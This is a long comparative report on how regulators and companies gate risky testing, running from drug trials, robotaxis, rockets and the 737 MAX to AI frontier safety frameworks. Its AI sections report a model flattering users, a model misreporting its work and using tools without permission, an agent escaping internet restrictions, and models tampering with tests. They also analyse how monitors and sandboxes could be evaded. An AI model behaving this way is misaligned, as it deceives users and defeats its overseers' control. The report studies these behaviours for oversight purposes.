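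Pfizer's trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib, which had about 15,000 participants, shows how well interim results can be kept from a company's managers. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's managers told investors how promising the drug was. Two days later the company ended the trial because the monitoring board had found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. Only someone who could compare the two groups could have seen the problem, since some people at high risk of heart disease die in any trial of that size.

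The sponsor normally appoints and pays the board, and can reject its advice. American rules require a board only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, though large trials of serious diseases usually have one. A sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would still have to answer to the FDA and the ethics boards, and might be sued.

### Seven days and fifteen days

Sponsors must also urgently report any individual case that is serious and unexpected if there is evidence that the drug caused it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* as it stood in July 2026. Serious cases include deaths, immediate threats to life, hospital stays, lasting incapacity and birth defects. A case is unexpected if the sponsor's summary of known risks does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific.

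Suppose a hospital tells the sponsor on 1 June that a volunteer's liver tissue is dying. This counts as unexpected if the summary mentions only hepatitis. If the volunteer is in immediate danger and the evidence points to the drug, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days, by 8 June. If there is no immediate danger, the sponsor has 15 days from the day it determines that the case qualifies, so a sponsor that decides on 10 June has until 25 June. The FDA's plain-language summary, *IND Application Reporting*, instead counts the 15 days from when the sponsor first receives the information, which leaves less room for delay. The 15-day report also goes to every doctor running a trial of the drug.

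The evidence needed to report an event depends on how common the event is. One case is enough if the event is rare and known to be strongly linked to drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions. For heart attacks in a trial of elderly patients, the sponsor must show that they are more common among those taking the drug. Sponsors must also report animal results that suggest a significant risk to humans, and any clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction they had already listed, so they have to keep counting listed reactions.

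The rules do not count a reaction as life-threatening just because it could have killed the patient had it been more severe. In this respect they are much narrower than the nuclear reporting rules, which cover faults that could have disabled a safety system.

### Uber moves to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because an employee monitored each car from the driver's seat. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them.

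On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could not classify anyone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian, so its label for her kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and lost track of where she was going. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking so that the car would not stop for false alarms. They had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car, because they feared it would interfere with their own system.

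The main remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. *The Information*, a technology news site, later reported that an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day and that operators were poorly trained.

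The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against operators getting bored while watching a system that usually works. It traced all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight, and recommended that the state require developers to apply before testing and explain how they would manage the risks.

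Uber stopped testing after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. In December 2018 the company resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking turned on. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What Cruise left out

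California began allowing tests of autonomous cars with drivers on public roads in September 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue permits for driverless testing from April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The Public Utilities Commission, a separate body, decides whether a company may charge passengers. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department had objected that the cars got in the way of its engines. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

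On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

When Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day, they didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman, though more than a hundred employees knew by then. The DMV said the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to disclose the dragging by showing the full video but had trouble playing it over a poor internet connection. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude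 that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company could still test with drivers. The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*, then in force, required a company that lost a testing permit to stop until the DMV verified its corrections and lifted the suspension.

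Cruise had also left the dragging out of its federal crash reports. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits. Those permits were worth far more than the fines, so the threat of suspension gave companies a strong reason to be candid. But the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits only because a second agency had a fuller account of the crash.

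### California's gates since April 2026

California replaced its rules for testing autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must still test with a driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles for each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, which the state previously did not allow companies to test. American drivers average very roughly one death per 80 million miles, so even a million miles without a crash is little evidence of how often a vehicle would have a fatal one.

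Companies must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. The DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. This requirement goes further than federal policy, which since before the Uber crash has only encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments. The DMV must also be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules do not define, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can then weigh evidence that no formula would capture, but a vehicle company, unlike a rocket company subject to the FAA's casualty limits, can't calculate in advance whether it will pass.

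A permit covers stated conditions. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply again before it makes any of seven changes, such as entering a new area, raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or operating during new hours. For a light vehicle, the new application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A software update alone is not one of the seven changes, although new software can change how a car drives on the same streets at the same speed.

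The DMV now has explicit powers to restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. It can reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, or require test drivers in its cars again. It can suspend a permit at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can have a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but it must keep its cars off the road meanwhile, and the official who hears the case also works for the DMV. The service resumes when the DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

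People outside the trial have also gained some direct influence. A fire chief or other emergency official can mark off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These rules may change. According to Covington, the truckers' union has promised to sue, and politicians in California and Washington want to overturn them.

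### Five days after a crash

A driverless car needs no federal approval before it goes on the road, provided it meets the ordinary vehicle standards, and manufacturers certify that themselves. NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. Since 2021 it has required the companies it names to report crashes. The current version of this requirement took effect in June 2025 and lasts three years.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash within five days if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and anyone died, went to hospital for treatment or was struck while walking or cycling. The same deadline applies if an airbag inflated or, for a fully automated system, a vehicle was towed. Earlier versions allowed one day. Companies report less damaging crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. The five days start when the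 company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it has not verified the facts. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep part of a report confidential, including the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that this can hide critical details from the public. The Cruise case illustrates the concern, because the dragging would have appeared in the written account.

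NHTSA declined to change its crash-reporting order in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected compulsory reports of near misses because they would add to companies' burden, though it plans to make the order a permanent rule. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses had already recorded driverless Waymo taxis illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The order didn't require Waymo to report these incidents because the taxis had hit nobody. The school district, which had no power to stop the taxis, counted about twenty cases in the autumn of 2025 and asked Waymo to keep them off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, but in December it recalled its software.

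### Naming the damage before the launch

Rocket developers often expect to destroy test vehicles. The FAA normally treats the unplanned loss of a rocket as a mishap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* then requires the company to report the event, investigate it and take steps to prevent another. The FAA oversees the investigation. Flights can resume once the agency accepts the findings, or earlier if it decides the failure did not endanger the public.

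If the vehicle breaks in a way the company described to the FAA in advance, the loss is generally not a mishap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Test-induced damage* requires the company to tell the FAA about the possible damage early enough for the agency to evaluate it. The application describes the aims and limits of the test, the expected outcomes and what the company is unsure about. The exception does not apply if anyone dies or is seriously injured, if someone else's property is damaged, or if hazardous debris leaves the area set aside for it.

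Before the fourth flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in June 2024, the FAA agreed that it would not require an investigation if the heat shield failed during re-entry, the flaps could not control the ship, or the engines failed during the landing burn. The ship came down in the Indian Ocean with a badly burned flap, and the FAA required no investigation. On the ninth flight, in May 2025, SpaceX lost both the booster and the upper stage. The FAA ruled that an agreed exception covered the loss of the booster, but ordered an investigation into the loss of the upper stage.

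The case for allowing planned failure is fairly strong when no one is aboard. A company that flies cheap prototypes until they break can discover faults that analysis would miss. If every loss grounded the programme, the company would have a reason to test timidly and leave those faults for a later flight with people aboard. Stating the expected damage before the flight also guards against what happened with the shuttle's O-rings, because it commits the company to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

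Even so, a predicted failure can have an unpredicted cause. A flap may burn through because of the heat the engineers expected or because of a flaw in the metal that nobody suspected, and if the failure is exempt, the FAA doesn't require the company to find out which. A company could also list so many possible failures that hardly any loss would count as unexpected, so how much the exemption covers depends on how critically the FAA reviews the list.

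The argument is also less convincing once a failure affects people outside the test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight test areas* limits aircraft test flights to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. But Starship's route from Texas passes over the Gulf and the Caribbean, which airliners cross all day. On 16 January 2025 its upper stage broke up and scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands, where it damaged a car. Controllers closed airspace and held or diverted aircraft. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that three planes carrying about 450 people had declared fuel emergencies and flown through the closed zone.

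The FAA let SpaceX fly again while the investigation into this mishap was still open. On 6 March the next upper stage broke up at a similar point in the flight, though SpaceX said the cause was different. The breakup disrupted about 240 airline flights. Before the ninth flight, the FAA extended the zone closed to aircraft from 885 to about 1,600 nautical miles and made SpaceX launch outside the busiest hours.

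Closing more airspace reduces the chance that debris will hit a plane, but it delays more passengers, who gain nothing from the test. The FAA's limits on expected casualties don't cover those delays. To account for them, an agency would have to set a separate limit on disruption or make the company pay for it.

### When the company's staff act for the regulator

All these gates depend on officials who understand the technology well enough to refuse permission. The FAA has long had too few of them, so it authorises employees of aircraft makers to approve much of the design work on its behalf. Under a 2009 arrangement, Boeing managed the unit in which its own such employees worked. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself. Flying had also become much safer during decades of delegation, so the practice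 was not obviously reckless.

The 737 MAX showed how FAA oversight could fail. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down if the one sensor it was using at the time indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to a unit within Boeing.

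In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The following month the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days later.

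A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

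It is less clear that the FAA's own engineers would have caught the danger. They also relied on Boeing's description of MCAS, and foreign regulators had accepted the aircraft. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge whether it could safely delegate the work. A regulator can let a company check its own routine calculations with little danger, but it has to understand a new and critical function before deciding who should approve it, and it needs to know when that function changes.

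The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020 but continued to do the final inspection of each new aircraft itself. A law passed the next month made it a civil offence for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees acting for the FAA, and let those employees communicate directly with the agency's staff. But in February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress reported that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still worried about retaliation. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could face similar pressure if the company controls their pay or access.

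In September 2025 the FAA began to return some of the authority it had withheld from Boeing. Boeing employees and FAA inspectors would issue the final certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, which would let the FAA compare their findings.

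## How do AI developers stage their tests and accept the risk?

An American AI developer does not need a licence like the one a rocket company needs, so it makes most of the decisions about whether a model can move to the next stage. It decides when a model has passed its tests, and it usually chooses the tests too.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

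Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse while outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether software could detect it. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it had never said how much misuse would have stopped the next release. Withholding the full model had also become less effective, because in August two recent graduates published their own copy and estimated that anyone could make one for about $50,000.

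A drug company gives the same drug to more people at each stage, but OpenAI released a larger model at each stage. A larger model can do things that a smaller one can't, so months of uneventful use of the small model were weak evidence about the large one. Developers now mostly widen access to one finished model, which avoids this problem until they release the next one.

### What the frameworks require

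In 2023 developers began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined three of these policies in an early comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. The three companies' frameworks now differ on that point and several others.

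| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a gate | A model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" capability | A regular risk report falls due, or a much more capable model is ready | Early-warning tests suggest that a model is near a "Critical Capability Level" |
| Evidence | One report on capabilities and one on safeguards | A report on capabilities, threats, safeguards and overall risk | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
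| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Internal deployment | Covered for some capabilities | Covered if the model could add significant risk | Covered for large-scale use of some models |
| Tolerable harm | Defines "severe harm" but not how likely it may be | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |

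Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests of a model's ability to break into computers. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The model counts as High if it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards during development and must halt development until it has specified them.

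Staff then write a second report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his designee then decides and accepts the residual risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

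On paper, OpenAI's process for accepting risk is sound, with a named authority, a stated residual risk and a record, but the authority isn't independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without it, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted people with no responsibility for the schedule to control NASA's waivers. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the company's products and revenue, and nobody involved in the decision represents outsiders whom a test might harm.

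The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the company for covering misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in internal deployment. But it objected that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves little to hold the company to.

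In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, its next model. It was still rewriting the framework that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused the Astra work that did not meet new, stricter security requirements and continued the rest. This honoured the promise to halt in the clause on Critical models if the new requirements amounted to the Critical standard that the framework lacked, which an outsider can't easily judge.

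By November OpenAI was describing its practice by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave. During internal deployment, it depends more on the model's training, and employees who use the model in their work can give it much more access, including to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The safety review is less formal than it sounds, since OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

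OpenAI also has the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which addresses its legal duties. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in certain cases, where a model might evade human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation and goes further than current law.

Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, for speeding up AI research and, more tentatively, for models that might undermine human control. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the framework's approval rule, which says that when a model sets off an alert, "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils approve the plan for that model. The quoted wording does not make clear who would have to sign, or whether one council could overrule another.

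### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic used a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. It promised to pause training more capable models if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

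The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic itself publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. Outside reviewers examine the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The old thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic's models had become good enough at biology that quick tests could no longer rule out danger, but passing a quick test does not show that a model would help an amateur in a real laboratory. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time they finished. The security planned for the highest levels, against state-backed attackers, probably needed government help that Anthropic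 could not count on.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told *Time* he feared that, without a fixed threshold, danger could grow a little with each model and never set off an alarm. NASA came to accept O-ring damage in the same gradual way.

The argument about careless rivals is serious, but it doesn't fully support the new rule. A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because that's when a company is most tempted to go on. A company that will pause only while it is well ahead has promised to stop when it has little to lose. However, the old promise was weaker than it looked, because version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without them.

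Developers have continued to pause work on their models without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These pauses suggest that developers can show restraint despite competition. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough, and nobody outside could have forced it to pause for longer.

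### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each framework on every criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard), and gave commitments worded "we may" lower scores than those worded "we will". One researcher drafted the scores for risk governance, another drafted the rest, and two more checked them for consistency.

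| | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low scores can't all be due to the field being new. Companies could improve most on governance by copying each other, presumably because it is easier to set up an audit committee like those at banks than to invent a way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

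All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, which was among the weakest areas the researchers found. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, for describing the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. For misuse, xAI gave a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and says its levels for misaligned models are too exploratory to have criteria for accepting risk.

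No company states what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A model with a 1 in 50 chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people would cause 100 deaths on average, while one with a 1 in 5 million chance would cause a thousandth of a death. Under OpenAI's framework both carry a risk of severe harm, and in both cases the company has to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. Regulators of rockets and factories set their limits on the quantity that AI companies leave out. No AI company states a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts to trick a model that may succeed, or describes how it chose its risk tolerance. Almost none mentions seeking outside advice on that choice.

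The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A draft of its framework also set specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

The ranking depends partly on the method. SaferAI placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent because it covers more than written commitments. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. The scores for Anthropic predate version 3.0. These points do little to weaken the finding on tolerance, which anyone can check by looking for a probability in the documents.

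Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders who want to hold them to account. It is hard to show that a company has exceeded a limit that its policy doesn't state.

### Four decisions at the gate

The companies' actual decisions show more about their tolerance than these documents do.

| Decision | What the company knew | What it did |
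|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests and user trials went well, but some expert testers felt that something was off | Released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Gave it only to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model had reached Critical in cybersecurity | Released it with advanced cyber features blocked for most users |
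| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model deceived users more than its predecessor and overstepped its authority | Did not release it |

OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update on the basis of the favourable results. It began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision. It promised that such concerns could block future releases even when the measurements looked good. As on the night before the Challenger launch, only the people who wanted to go ahead had figures to support their position.

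Anthropic instead restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. It set no date for the next stage. The restriction protected outsiders only as far as those organisations kept their access secure and used it as agreed.

OpenAI gave most customers a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about hacking, and gave a small group of testers the model's full cyber abilities. Two months later, on 5 November, it began the next stage by releasing GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers, with wider access for approved security professionals to follow within weeks, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. Splitting a model this way lets ordinary users have the harmless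 parts early, but it makes public safety depend on the refusals, which people will try to get round, and on how well the company vets its customers.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. This time researchers' concerns were enough to stop a release, though OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as normal business because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

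Only the decision on GPT-6 Astra clearly followed from a framework's thresholds. Flattery falls outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the version of its framework published ten days before the GPT-4o update had also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because the model was worse than its predecessor. Good judgement can catch dangers that nobody wrote down, but outsiders can't predict it, and it may change when a competitor is ahead. Routinely comparing each model with the last one is also risky, because a new model that is as bad as its predecessor would pass.

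### A safety case for training

All four decisions concerned finished models. On 29 September 2026, nine days after the agent's escape that led to the September halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which deals with an earlier stage, training. California requires safety cases for driverless cars, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

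OpenAI's guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. This is where a model can learn to cheat, for instance by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal has three parts:

- **Alignment:** staff check the training tasks, penalise cheating and measure whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Some results would block the run.
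- **Containment:** staff set copies of the model from partway through training to attack its own sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, and close the gaps they find. Logs go into storage that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** a live system watches for dangerous actions, alerts someone on duty and automatically pauses the run.

Mowshowitz adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. Before it began, staff would imagine how it might go wrong and record any dissent. They would also write down the remaining risks, and the company would still be able to return to an earlier version of the model.

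A developer's safety case might argue that a run won't harm anyone outside the company because the model is unlikely to attack anything, would probably fail to get out if it did, and would trigger an alarm in time if it succeeded. Suppose each of these three safeguards fails one time in ten when needed. If the failures are independent, all three happen together in one run in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But a model clever enough to leave its sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor missed every escape, all three safeguards would fail in 1 run in 100. A convincing safety case would need evidence that one ability can't defeat several safeguards, and testing each safeguard separately doesn't provide it.

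*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can show that the system isn't capable of causing one, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable. OpenAI's proposal relies on the second and third.

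The proposal is less strict than a rule that no run may continue without a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear at each level. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz thinks following all of them would be a large improvement but still wouldn't make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto too. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would bring AI training closer to the nuclear rules on reporting near misses.

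Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases into its process. Outsiders would learn most from one that OpenAI had rejected.

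On 30 November OpenAI proposed that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models above agreed levels of capability. The proposal came in a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. At the first level, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. Shared requirements would ease the worry behind Anthropic's version 3.0, because a company that stopped out of caution would no longer fall behind.

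The levels are hard to measure. OpenAI prefers to start with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and combine it with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce it.

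### Learning by releasing

Developers defend gradual release with the usual argument for staged tests, that some faults show up only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. More testing beforehand might never have revealed those faults, because nobody knew what to test for, as was also the case with GPT-4o's flattery.

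Limited release can also help people who take no part in it. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The company also reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers of the Linux operating system, with proposed repairs. If attackers will get similar tools anyway, a head start helps defenders a lot, though it helps less if maintainers can't repair flaws as quickly as the model finds them.

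However, each stage differs from the one before in how much the model is used and by whom, and these differences can matter a great deal. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A limited release with 100,000 tasks has about a one in ten chance of revealing the problem. After general release, at 20 million tasks a day, it would happen about 20 times a day. Employees and vetted customers seldom try to defeat the safeguards, but the public includes people who spend most of their time trying and who keep inventing new methods. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

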